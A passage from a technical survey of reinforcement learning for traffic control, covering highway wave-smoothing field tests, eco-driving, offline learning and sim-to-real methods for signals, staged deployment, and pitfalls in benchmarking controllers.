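Jang and colleagues trained on speeds that an instrumented car had recorded on I-24, because a full simulation of the highway would have been slow to run and hard to calibrate. In their single-lane simulator, the first car replayed a recording, the agent followed it, and 24 IDM cars followed the agent. The replayed car could not react to the agent, but this matters less here than in the driving tests of the previous section, because a driver in a single lane has little reason to react to the cars behind. Lane changes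 are an exception, and the team used a separate model of them to test the controllers.

The reward went through four versions. The first penalised the agent's own fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars either crashed to avoid further penalties, presumably because a crash ended the episode, or left very large gaps. The second added a point for every time step and a penalty for extreme gaps, which did not solve this. The third penalised the fuel use of the agent and all 24 followers. The crashes stopped, but the agent still stayed as far back as the rules allowed, so the fourth added a small penalty for large gaps. A reward based on fuel has a flaw similar to that of the reward that led agents to block a ramp, because a parked car burns very little fuel.

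Jang and colleagues tested the final controller in simulations where it drove 4% of the cars. It cut fuel per mile by 17–23% in traffic with a large wave, compared with 12–15% for the best of the candidates that did not use reinforcement learning. At a bottleneck it saved about 3%, while the best of those candidates saved 4–5%. These figures come from one recorded trajectory per situation. In free-flowing traffic, an agent trained for congestion slowed traffic by 28–34%, so the final controller switched to a second learned policy above 60 mph. That policy kept traffic moving but saved no fuel.

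### Limits on the learned controller

The policy chose the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, and a small computer entered them by sending the equivalent of button presses. The policy could not apply the brakes or accelerator directly, and the carmaker's system still managed following distances and responded to other drivers' lane changes. This indirect control let the team use many ordinary cars and keep their built-in safety functions.

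Further limits kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The three gap settings corresponded to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. At 15 m/s, the longest gap is only about 12 metres longer than the shortest, so the policy had to lower the speed setting to open a larger gap.

The policy also did not receive the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 metres. A central program suggested speeds, using reports from the test cars and a commercial traffic feed. The feed averaged all lanes over sections of about half a mile and arrived roughly three minutes late. A wave moving backwards at 5 m/s would travel 900 metres in that time, so the program had to estimate how traffic had changed since the measurements.

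### What the highway test measured

Most of the fleet used ordinary cruise control on Monday, and bad weather kept the fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controller ran on Wednesday, when the central server failed for about ten minutes, and on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday all 100 cars ran without a recorded fault.

A system of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch. Jang and colleagues estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration, then compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower close behind a controlled car. In slower traffic on Friday, the area spanned by typical speeds and accelerations was about 16% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than at 300–600 metres.

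This pattern is consistent with smoothing, but it doesn't show how much fuel the controllers saved. Nobody could observe the same traffic without the controlled cars, and traffic varied too much between days for a simple before-and-after comparison. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. The analysis measured fuel consumption at each instant, which tends to be lower at lower speeds, so slower driving may explain some of the difference even if the waves were no smaller. Cars near the test fleet may also have been on the road at different times or places from cars farther away.

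The test can't show that learning was necessary either. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller, driving in one of four lanes, reduced speed oscillations during the same experiment.

### How much there is to save

Ji and colleagues calculated how much CO₂ smoother driving could save on the same highway. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of camera data in 2024. For each trip, they calculated a smoother one that took the same time, with the vehicle never ahead of its original position and never more than a set distance behind it. With a limit of 0.1 miles, or about 160 metres, passenger cars would have emitted 9.8–14.1% less CO₂, depending on the lane. With a 32-metre limit, the saving was still 6–11%. Heavy trucks could save 26–32% with the longer limit, which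 makes them attractive candidates for such controllers.

The potential savings varied from 2.5% to about 17% between days. They were lowest when an incident closed several lanes, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long, deep slowdown. These estimates assume that each car has advance information about the traffic ahead, so a car with a real controller would probably save less on its own trip. They leave out any benefit to the cars behind.

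In their review of earlier work, Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% reduction from Jang and colleagues' field test of learned controllers on 100 cars. Ji and colleagues calculate about the same reduction when every car drives with perfect foresight. The two figures use different emission models, but it would still be surprising if 100 cars produced a saving of that size across all traffic. Without a counterfactual, the field-test figure can only be an indirect estimate.

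### Where the car-following model mattered

Stern and colleagues used a driver model fitted to data to help tune their controllers, but they measured the results with real drivers, so the outcome on the ring did not depend on whether the model was right. The learned controllers were model-free, but they trained among simulated drivers who followed hand-built rules. In the I-24 work, the IDM cars also determined much of the reward. Training improved sharply once the reward included their fuel use, although that version also had a longer planning horizon and a record of the previous car's recent speeds, which may have helped.

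The savings in simulation depend heavily on how strongly those drivers amplify waves. Jang and colleagues chose IDM settings to make waves grow. If the preferred time gap in the formula rises from 1.24 to about 2.1 seconds, small waves at 10 m/s stop growing, and a smoothing agent has much less to correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that rules such as IDM capture overall traffic patterns but struggle to reproduce how individual drivers vary and adapt. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) argues that such variation can itself steady traffic, so simulations that miss it may overestimate the savings. The highway test involved real drivers but had no counterfactual, so it could not measure the error in the simulated savings.

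### Eco-driving at signals

Traffic signals also make cars stop and start. An equipped car can sometimes avoid this by slowing down early, which is called eco-driving. Suppose a car is 280 metres from a red light that will turn green in 28 seconds. At 14 m/s it arrives after 20 seconds and has to stop. At 10 m/s it arrives as the light changes. A 1,500-kilogram car needs 147 kilojoules to get back to 14 m/s from a standstill, but only 72 kilojoules from 10 m/s. Cars behind the equipped one can benefit too.

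*Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) points out that nearly four decades of research on eco-driving have not led to its large-scale use. The paper analyses eco-driving across whole cities because small studies can miss what determines the benefit. Analysis at this scale is difficult because each combination of intersection and traffic is a separate control problem.

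The benefit need not be proportional to the share of equipped cars. If cars approach a single-lane signal in groups of ten and 10% of all cars are equipped, about 41% are either equipped or behind an equipped car in their group. That 41% would be lower on a wider road, where drivers can overtake. A city-wide estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the assumed share of equipped cars and how other drivers respond.

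A controller also has to work at intersections it was not trained on. *IntersectionZoo* (2024) tests this with one million simulated scenarios based on real data, which vary in factors such as temperature, road conditions and demand. The agents control a fleet of cars and try to reduce its total emissions. Popular multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms generalised poorly across these scenarios, so good results at a few intersections are weak evidence that a controller will work across a whole city.

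An error in the simulated gap between departing cars can mislead an eco-driving agent as well as a signal agent. If ten cars are waiting and real drivers leave 2.4 seconds apart instead of the simulated 2, an equipped car that times its approach for the simulated queue arrives four seconds early and still has to brake.

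## Learning from recorded data and moving from simulator to street

An agent trained on live signals would learn from real gaps between departing cars instead of simulated ones, but its random choices would delay drivers, by a combined half hour for every hour of training in the earlier example. Few cities would accept lights that turn red in front of a long queue as an experiment. Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis cite both cost and safety as reasons to train in simulation.

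An agent can avoid exploring freely on the street in two ways. It can learn from records of how traffic responded to the existing signals, which is called offline reinforcement learning, or it can train in a simulator and then move to the street. Alsaqabi uses "offline" differently, to describe the training of the Kuwait controller, which learned by trial and error in the SUMO simulator.

### Why a learner overrates actions missing from the log

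Q-learning can train on transitions logged under another controller, but the term max Q(s′, a′) in its update includes actions that the old controller never took in the next state. A neural network still estimates values for these actions, and the log has no data to correct errors in those estimates.

Suppose four phases all have a true value of −50 in some state, but the log contains only one of them. The network estimates that phase's value correctly, but its estimate for each of the other three is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. At least one is too high seven times out of eight, so the maximum averages −41.25 instead of −50. The update passes this 8.75 error back to the previous state. If the same thing happens in every state and γ is 0.9, the overestimate grows to 0.9 × 8.75 / (1 − 0.9), or about 79. The agent then values even the logged phase at +29, although every reward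 is negative.

An agent that was still controlling traffic would try the overrated phase, observe longer queues and lower its estimate. *Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Energy-Efficient UAV-Assisted Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that a DQN can learn from old transitions in its replay memory because it also keeps collecting new ones. Offline learners can't collect new transitions, so most offline methods are deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some keep the policy close to the logged actions, while others reduce the estimated value of actions outside the log.

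### A-DAC: a decision process inferred from cyclic timing

Staying close to the logged actions is little help when the log comes from a signal that cycles through its phases regardless of traffic. Kunjir and Chawla (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, designed A-DAC for such logs. It works as follows:

1. The program collects every state that followed an action in the log. These become the only states in its model.
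2. For each state and action, it finds the most similar logged cases in which the controller took that action, five by default.
3. It assumes that the action will lead to one of the states that followed those cases, with equal probability.
4. It averages the rewards from those cases and subtracts a penalty that grows with their distance from the state in question.
5. It solves the Bellman equation for this model by dynamic programming. When the controller meets a new state, it repeats steps 2 to 4 and looks up the values of the predicted next states.

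The reward in step 4 is

R̃(s, a) = (1/k) Σ [rᵢ − r_max × dᵢ]

where k is the number of similar cases, rᵢ the reward in case i and r_max the highest of those rewards. The distance dᵢ is a fraction of the greatest distance between cases in the log.

Kunjir and Chawla illustrate this with six records from a two-road intersection, where the reward is the number of cars served:

| Road with green | Cars north–south | Cars east–west | Cars served |
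|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| North–south | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| North–south | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| East–west | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| East–west | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| East–west | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose one car is now on the north–south road and five are on the east–west road. With k = 3, the plain averages are 2.67 for north–south and 2 for east–west, so the wrong road looks better. The case with six north–south cars raised the north–south average, though it hardly resembles the present state. The average distance is 0.53 for the north–south cases and 0.15 for the east–west ones. The penalties are 4 × 0.53 = 2.12 and 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, which leaves a reward of 0.55 for north–south and a higher reward of 1.70 for east–west.

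A-DAC's predecessor, DAC, applies one penalty rate to the whole log, and its results depend heavily on that rate. Kunjir and Chawla had to test six versions in the simulator to find a good one, and an engineer with only a log could not do this. A-DAC sets the penalty automatically, but its formula requires rewards of zero or more. If the reward were a queue penalty, r_max would be negative and unfamiliar actions would get a bonus instead of a penalty, so the engineer would first have to add a constant to every reward.

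Under certain smoothness conditions, A-DAC's policy falls short of the best possible return by at most (2ε + d̄ × R_max)/(1 − γ), with high probability. Here ε is the error from averaging only a few cases, d̄ is the worst average distance to similar cases, and R_max is the highest possible reward. No policy can earn more than R_max/(1 − γ), so a d̄ of 0.1 adds 10% of that maximum to the possible shortfall. The guarantee is weak for a congested week if the log covers only quiet ones, because d̄ would be large.

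### Results on the roundabout

The main test used a simulated roundabout with 10 signals, 11 phases and 68 loop detectors. Kunjir and Chawla generated logs of one day and one week under cyclic control. Two model-free offline methods, BCQ and TD3+BC, failed to improve on the cyclic policy. Two model-based methods that predict traffic with neural networks, MOReL and MOPO, also failed, so having a learned model was not enough on these logs. A-DAC, whose model averages similar recorded cases, improved on the cyclic policy considerably, and with a week of data it matched a DQN agent that had trained by trial and error for nearly 100,000 steps.

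When the log came from a partly trained agent, the best method was instead TD3+BC, whose training rewards copying logged actions as well as achieving high values. It presumably did well because those actions were already sensible. A city with fixed-time signals has more reason to try A-DAC, while one with a good adaptive system might prefer a method that stays close to that system's actions.

With A-DAC, the engineer must also choose whether to use raw detector counts or have a trained network convert them first, and can't determine from the log which will work best. With the week-long cyclic log, A-DAC scored 487 using raw counts, 507 using a network trained with BCQ, and 460 using one trained with DQN. With the one-day log, raw counts did best. All the logs came from SUMO, with demand based on real hourly trip totals. The reward counted only throughput, so the results provide little evidence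 about queues or long waits.

### DataLight: how much data is enough

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DataLight*, build on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unlogged actions directly. It adds this term to the usual training error:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)

where the sum runs over all actions and a_log is the logged one. If the logged phase is worth −50 and the network values an unlogged one at −40, the term is about 10, and training pushes the unlogged value down. At −60, the term is almost zero.

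DataLight trained on logs from controllers of very different quality in the CityFlow simulator. These are average travel times in seconds for one set of traffic in Jinan, where fixed-time control took 429 and max-pressure 270:

| Source of the log | Imitation | DataLight |
|---|---|---|
| Random phases | 1,489 | 239 |
| FRAP, an earlier learned controller | 440 | 239 |
| Advanced-CoLight, a stronger one | 247 | 235 |

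A policy trained by imitation is only as good as the controller it copies, but DataLight learned almost as much from logs of random phases as from expert logs. No city will run its signals at random, so the results from fixed-time logs are more relevant. After DataLight was trained on a mixture of fixed-time logs, its travel times were 250–265 seconds, still shorter than those of max-pressure.

Performance fell only slightly when Zhang and colleagues cut the log from 100,000 transitions to 30,000, but it was clearly worse with fewer than 10,000. Training was unstable with fewer than 5,000 transitions from the expert controller, perhaps because an expert log contains few bad decisions. At 10 seconds per decision, collecting 10,000 transitions takes about 28 hours at one signal, or a little over two hours across 12 signals. A real log would probably have to be longer, because DataLight uses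 the exact positions and speeds of simulated vehicles up to 400 metres away.

### D2TSC: inferring the reward from coarse data

Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* that earlier offline studies rely on states and rewards that only a simulator can supply. Their system, D2TSC, uses the kind of data available from cameras at an intersection in Zhuzhou, China. The cameras report the flow in each lane every five minutes and the number of vehicles within 150 metres of the stop line every five seconds. They do not measure delay, so D2TSC infers it.

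The model assumes that cars arrive at a constant rate during a cycle and that the queue discharges at a higher constant rate on green. It then finds the rates and starting count that best fit the camera data. Suppose 0.2 cars arrive per second, the red lasts 60 seconds and the queue discharges at 0.5 cars per second. The queue reaches 12 cars and takes another 40 seconds to clear, so total delay is the area of a triangle, ½ × 12 × 100 = 600 car-seconds. The camera's range holds only 20 cars at 7.5 metres per car, but the model can infer whether more were waiting out of view from how the count changes as the queue moves off. In simulation, the inferred delays were close to the true ones.

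D2TSC makes one decision every five minutes, so a month of records has only about 8,600 transitions. Its learner updates values using only actions in the log, to avoid estimating values for unlogged actions. It also adds slight random noise to the recorded states to get more training data from a small log.

D2TSC's total delay averaged 4,526 over seven simulated test days, compared with 6,256 for the fixed plan and 4,612 for an expert-tuned adaptive controller already in commercial use at the intersection. An ordinary actor-critic method, trained on the same log without pessimism, scored 8,408, worse than the fixed plan. D2TSC's 2% advantage over the adaptive controller is small, and Li and colleagues report the best version from each training run, which an engineer could identify only by testing several versions.

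Li and colleagues used seven days of real records to build a simulator and train an imitation policy, then used both to generate 100 days of training data. The learner never interacted with the simulator, but any errors in the simulated traffic were still in the data it learned from.

### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies still rely heavily on simulated logs. *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) includes an offline signal controller trained on 30 episodes with the Jinan, Hangzhou and New York networks. For driving, *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses logs from a simulator built on recorded street scenes. Some of the logs come from a policy that acts at random, and its drives often end early in a collision or off the road. A learner benefits from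 these failures, but nobody could deliberately collect them in real traffic.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies offline learning to bus holding, where a controller delays some buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The controller learns from records of buses that ran without such control. With more than five episodes of data, variation in the spacing mostly stayed below 120 seconds, and more data brought little improvement. A small data requirement matters because routes and timetables change often. But the results come from training several versions on each log and picking the one with the most even spacing, so how to choose a version without testing remains an open question. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) extends offline learning to automated vehicles that cooperate in mixed traffic, using a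 learned model that incorporates traffic physics.

### Where the simulation-to-reality gap comes from

An agent trained in a simulator can try any action, but its experience may not match the street. Real drivers may behave differently from simulated ones, as in the earlier example where real cars left 2.4 seconds apart instead of 2. Detectors also make errors. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the cameras of one signal system classify road users with 97% accuracy. If errors are independent, the cameras have a 46% chance of mislabelling at least one of 20 road users. Mistaking a van for a car hardly matters, but a cyclist mistaken for a car could have too little time to cross.

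Data also arrive late. If the delay is three seconds, a queue that releases a car every two seconds is one or two cars shorter than the agent's state indicates, and a car approaching at 14 metres per second is 42 metres closer.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies traffic demand that differs from anything in training as a key challenge for practical use. Simulators also often omit pedestrians. One button press can extend a 7-second green to the 18 seconds needed for a crossing, causing a queue on the other road that the agent's own choices never produced in training.

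### Calibration and randomised simulation

Calibration adjusts the simulator until its output matches measurements. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) addresses the gap between simplified simulators and real signals. A simulator that matches one measurement may still predict others wrongly. If 14 cars pass in a 33-second green, drivers may be leaving 2.4 seconds apart from the start, or 2 seconds apart after an initial 5-second delay. Both versions fit the measurement, but the first predicts about six cars in a 15-second green and 25 in a 60-second green, while the second predicts five and 27 or 28. Engineers should therefore calibrate with greens of several lengths, particularly if the agent may choose lengths that the old plan never used.

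Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next, so the agent must learn a policy that works across the whole range. For example, the engineer might draw the gap between cars from 1.8 to 2.6 seconds, drop some detector readings and add pedestrian calls at random. Garg and colleagues consider this an effective way to reduce the mismatch between simulator and street. However, a policy trained for every plausible street may perform worse on the actual street than one trained specifically for it, and the range still has to include the problems that occur there.

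### Learned corrections to the simulator

A third method changes the effect of the agent's actions without changing the simulator's settings. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023) call their version UGAT in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*. UGAT uses two neural networks. A forward model, trained on data from the street, predicts the queues that would follow the agent's action there. An inverse model, trained in the simulator, finds the action that would produce those queues in the simulator, which then carries out that action instead of the agent's.

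Suppose a 10-second green releases five cars in the simulator but only two on a snowy street. When the agent gives green to a queue of ten cars, the forward model predicts that eight will remain. The inverse model then selects a phase meant to leave about eight cars in the simulator, perhaps one that serves only some of the lanes. The agent learns from this that its green clears fewer cars. The match may be poor because there are only eight phases to choose from.

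Both models can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. UGAT therefore estimates its uncertainty and keeps the agent's original action when that uncertainty exceeds its recent average. Da and colleagues trained in CityFlow, where the average travel time was 111 seconds, and tested under four other conditions:

| Condition | Direct transfer (s) | UGAT (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter loads | 159 | 145 |
| Heavier loads | 177 | 165 |
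| Rain | 206 | 183 |
| Snow | 332 | 284 |

The "real world" in this study is a second simulator, SUMO, with slower acceleration and braking and a delay before cars start moving. UGAT closed 19–30% of the gap between the two simulators. Some of the remaining gap comes from how the cars move rather than from the policy. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and need 28 seconds to reach 14 metres per second, so even an ideal controller would have longer travel times. Training a policy directly in the snowy version of SUMO would have shown how much of the gap a better controller could close.

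*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several intersections. Each signal's models also receive the states and actions of its neighbours. But a correction that assumes a neighbour will serve north–south is wrong if the program replaces that neighbour's action too. The program therefore corrects only some of the signals at a time, either in a fixed pattern or at random.

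With random corrections, travel time at three signals fell from 310 to 263 seconds in rain, but only from 473 to 456 in snow. At 16 signals, the reductions were 4–5%. The "real" environment was again SUMO. Turnau and colleagues chose the corrected policy with the lowest travel time in SUMO from 300 training rounds, but chose the directly transferred policy by its results in CityFlow. The comparison therefore favours the corrected policies. On a street, choosing a policy this way would mean testing hundreds of versions on drivers.

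A physical model can expose some errors that a second simulator would miss. Duckietown (2025) describes LibSignal++, a small testbed where cameras detect robot cars at working signals. It tests a controller with real detection errors, though not with human drivers.

### An order of steps for going live

Neither a good offline score nor a small gap between two simulators is enough to justify handing over a signal at once. An engineer can introduce the controller in four stages, with the condition for going back agreed before each one starts:

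| Stage | What the agent does | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logs | Chooses phases for recorded traffic | It requests a forbidden phase or often meets states unlike its training data: return to training |
| Running in parallel | Chooses phases from live data while the old controller runs the signal | Decisions arrive late, or predicted queues miss measured ones by more than a set margin: return to replay |
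| Limited hours | Controls the signal at chosen times under supervision | Average delay or the longest wait exceeds a set limit: return to running in parallel |
| Full control | Controls the signal all day | The same limit, or a change in the road, detectors or usual demand: return to limited hours |

Replay takes little effort and catches basic faults, but it can't measure how much the agent would reduce delay. If the agent would have ended a green 10 seconds early, the log still contains the queues that followed the full green. Running the agent in parallel with the old controller has the same limitation, but it also reveals late data and failed detectors. During the parallel run, the engineer can also check the simulator by giving it the old controller's actual phases and comparing the predicted queues with the measured ones.

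The effect on drivers can first be measured when the controller runs for limited hours. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach in a field experiment with a predictive controller that did not use reinforcement learning. The team chose places and times with the most potential to save energy, tested the sensing, processing and control equipment beforehand, and monitored the signals on the day. Moderate traffic is sensible for a first trial of a learned controller, because an error at peak time can cause a queue that lasts for hours. The company VivaCity's *smart junctions early adopter programme* offers monthly comparisons of its algorithm with the existing system during the trial.

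If the engineer sets the limit at a delay that the old controller exceeds in 5% of hours, an equally good agent would exceed it at least once on about half of all 14-hour days, assuming the hours are independent. Requiring two bad hours in a row before switching back reduces this to about 3% of days. Bad hours tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, and the engineer can calculate it from the old controller's records. An immediate hazard should return control to the old system without waiting for an hourly average.

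Running the agent for limited hours also records actions that the original log lacked because the old controller never took them. The engineer can use these records to retrain the agent or correct the simulator, but a retrained policy is a new controller and should start again at replay.

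## Testing whether a signal controller is better

Introducing a controller in stages works only if the engineer can tell whether it performs better than the old one. The comparison depends on how good the old controller was, which traffic the test covers and whose delay it includes. A poor choice of any of these can make a mediocre controller look impressive.

### Choosing a baseline

Fixed-time control is the easiest baseline to set up and usually the easiest to beat. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a language model trained by reinforcement learning on five sets of simulated traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel time was 21–44% shorter than under fixed-time control, but only 1.5–7% shorter than under max-pressure. Comparing the model only with fixed-time control would greatly overstate what the learning added.

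Ziemke, Alegre and Bazzan (2021), in *Reinforcement learning vs. rule-based adaptive traffic signal control*, complained that most researchers compare learned controllers only with a fixed-time plan. Their baseline was an adaptive rule by Lämmer and Helbing. For each phase, the rule divides the number of cars to be served by the time needed to serve them, then gives green to the phase with the highest result. If the current phase has 4 cars left and needs 8 seconds to serve them, its result is 0.5 cars per second. If 10 cars on the other road need 20 seconds of green after a 5-second change, the result for that phase is 0.4, so the signal stays as it is. The full rule also discourages interruptions and guarantees every road a green within a set period. A SARSA agent beat this rule at a single simulated intersection, which is better evidence for learning than beating a fixed plan.

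A commercial adaptive controller is another demanding baseline. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) reports simulated tests of a learned controller against one such system, MOVA. The learned controller did only slightly better in the first experiment, but significantly better at a much more complex intersection.

A good test compares the agent with a tuned actuated signal, max-pressure control and, where possible, the adaptive system the city would otherwise buy. All the controllers should have the same yellow, red clearance and minimum green times, and similar sensors. If the agent has a count of every car within 200 metres and the actuated signal has only one loop per lane, the test measures the value of the sensors as well as the value of learning. Max-pressure can use the same counts as the agent, so comparing the agent with it helps separate the two effects.

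### Counting every vehicle

Many simulations stop after an hour, with some cars still on the road. If the engineer averages only completed trips, a controller can score well by stranding the slowest cars. Suppose 1,000 cars enter the network. Controller A gets them all through in an average of 100 seconds. Controller B gets 900 through in an average of 80 seconds, and the other 100 have been on the road for an average of 600 seconds when the simulation ends. Including those 100 raises B's average from 80 to 132 seconds, which is still an underestimate because their trips aren't finished. As with the reward, the average should also include cars still waiting to enter the simulated road.

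*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) avoids the problem by testing controllers over a whole day at an intersection in Freiburg, Germany. Traffic falls almost to zero at night, so every controller had cleared its vehicles before the run ended. The demand came from detector counts on one day in February 2020. The agent had trained on randomly generated traffic, so that day's demand was new to it.

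Average delay over the whole intersection can hide longer waits for some drivers. If 1,440 cars an hour on the main road each save 3 seconds and 60 cars turning left each lose a minute, the average delay still falls by about half a second. Reporting delay separately for each movement shows the longer wait for cars turning left.

### RESCO and the best training episode

Around 2020, many researchers tested their controllers on road networks they had built themselves, so it was hard to know which controller was best. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO as a common benchmark. Its six tasks come from established SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with a single intersection, a corridor and a downtown area from each city. The agent picks a phase every 10 seconds, with 3 seconds of yellow if the phase changes.

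Ault and Sharon trained each learner with five random seeds. A seed determines the chance events in a run, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's random choices. A learner that succeeds with one seed can fail with another. The table gives the average delay in seconds in each learner's best training episode. DQN and PPO here have a separate agent for each signal, and FMA2C adds regional managers to the MA2C design.

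| Task | DQN | PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one signal | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, downtown | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one signal | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, downtown | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

The table is misleading. It shows PPO with the lowest delay in four of the six tasks, but PPO failed to converge in two tasks, and over the last ten episodes DQN did better than every other learner in all tasks except downtown Cologne. MPLight's delay of 78 seconds in downtown Ingolstadt comes from episode 64. Its training then went wrong, and it ended with a delay of more than 200 seconds.

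Picking the best episode makes even a stable controller look better than it is. If delay averages 60 seconds and varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 episodes will have a delay of about 47 seconds. An engineer can avoid this by choosing a version of the controller on one set of simulated days and reporting its delay on another.

Success on artificial road networks did not carry over to these tasks. On a 16-signal grid like the one its designers had used, FMA2C had 44% less delay than DQN, though the two may not have had the same sensor data. FMA2C had more delay than DQN in all six realistic tasks.

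RESCO's baselines are fixed-time control, max-pressure and a rule that serves the most cars. They don't include an actuated signal, although RESCO's DQN design came from earlier work that reported up to a 19.4% improvement over actuated control. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) uses RESCO to train and test controllers during traffic incidents, and *LibSignal* (2022) presents software that runs the same controller in both CityFlow and SUMO.

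### The same learners at 164 intersections

Six tasks are still a small sample of the world's intersections. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took RESCO's DQN, PPO and two versions of MPLight to 164 different intersections in Salt Lake City. They trained a separate controller for each method at each intersection, or 656 learned controllers in all. A method's overall score is

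E = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ

where sᵢ is its average delay at intersection i divided by the delay under an untuned fixed-time plan, and pᵢ is the share of the region's intersections that resemble i. A score below 1 means less delay than under the untuned plan.

The weights can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a learned controller scores 0.8 at large junctions, which make up 20% of the total, and 1.3 at the rest, where lower is better. Its overall score is 1.2, which is worse than that of a tuned plan that scores 0.9 everywhere. A researcher who tested only a large junction would choose the learned controller.

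The results were similar in Salt Lake City, where PPO's overall score was about 1.7, the worst of all the methods, although it had scored 0.84 at RESCO's single Ingolstadt intersection. Tuned fixed-time plans and max-pressure both did significantly better than all four learned controllers.

Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence against reinforcement learning. Their comparison does have a weakness, because they tuned the fixed-time plans, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, but did not tune the learners' settings or repeat the training with several seeds. Some of the bad scores may therefore come from failed training runs that an engineer would notice and repeat. A city with hundreds of signals would still have to pay for the extra tuning and training.

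Training at every intersection takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues also tried grouping similar intersections and training at one typical intersection from each group. This took about half as many training runs and gave reasonably accurate estimates of the scores. They recommend publishing the spread of scores as well as the average, because readers can't tell from the average alone whether a method does slightly better everywhere or does slightly better at most intersections and fails badly at a few.

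### Eight-phase control against an optimised actuated signal

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues used a much stronger baseline in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They compared their eight-phase PPO agent with an actuated signal that had detectors for every movement and the same minimum greens and clearance times. They optimised the actuated signal's timings for each demand pattern with Synchro, a signal-timing program.

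One agent trained only on demand pattern A, and another on patterns A, B and C. Each test consisted of ten two-hour runs, with the first 15 minutes left out while traffic built up. On pattern A, delay was lower than under actuated control by these percentages:

| Movement | Trained on A | Trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound left | 27.3 | 25.8 |
| Eastbound through | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Westbound left | 23.1 | 18.5 |
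| Westbound through | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Northbound left | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Northbound through | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| Southbound left | 29.7 | 23.4 |
| Southbound through | 28.3 | 30.0 |

The east–west road is the main one, and its through traffic gained least. If most drivers go straight along the main road, the saving for the whole intersection is probably in the lower half of the 11–32% range.

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested both agents on patterns D, E and F, which neither had trained on. They measured the difference between two patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Pattern D is 0.603 from A, the largest difference in the set. On D, the agents were compared with an actuated signal whose timings were made for that pattern.

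On pattern D, the agent trained only on A caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound through and left-turning traffic. The agent trained on three patterns did better than actuated control for most movements, particularly the busy ones, but slightly worse for the northbound and southbound left turns, which carried only 60 cars an hour. On pattern E, which is only 0.216 from A, both agents did better than actuated control for most movements but not for westbound through traffic. On F, the agent trained on three patterns did much better than the other agent for the busier left turns and side-road through movements. These results appear only in charts, without percentages.

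The abstract describes the agent trained on three patterns as "consistently outperforming" actuated control, which leaves out these exceptions. The left turns probably did worse for the same reason a quiet side road does when the reward sums delay over the whole intersection.

The evidence for robustness is also a little weaker than it would be with three distinct unseen patterns. D and F are nearly the same, differing by only 0.103. The agent trained on three patterns had practised on B, which is 0.349 from D, so D was more familiar to it than to the other agent. The evidence supports training on varied demand, but it doesn't show how either agent would cope with traffic unlike any it had practised on.

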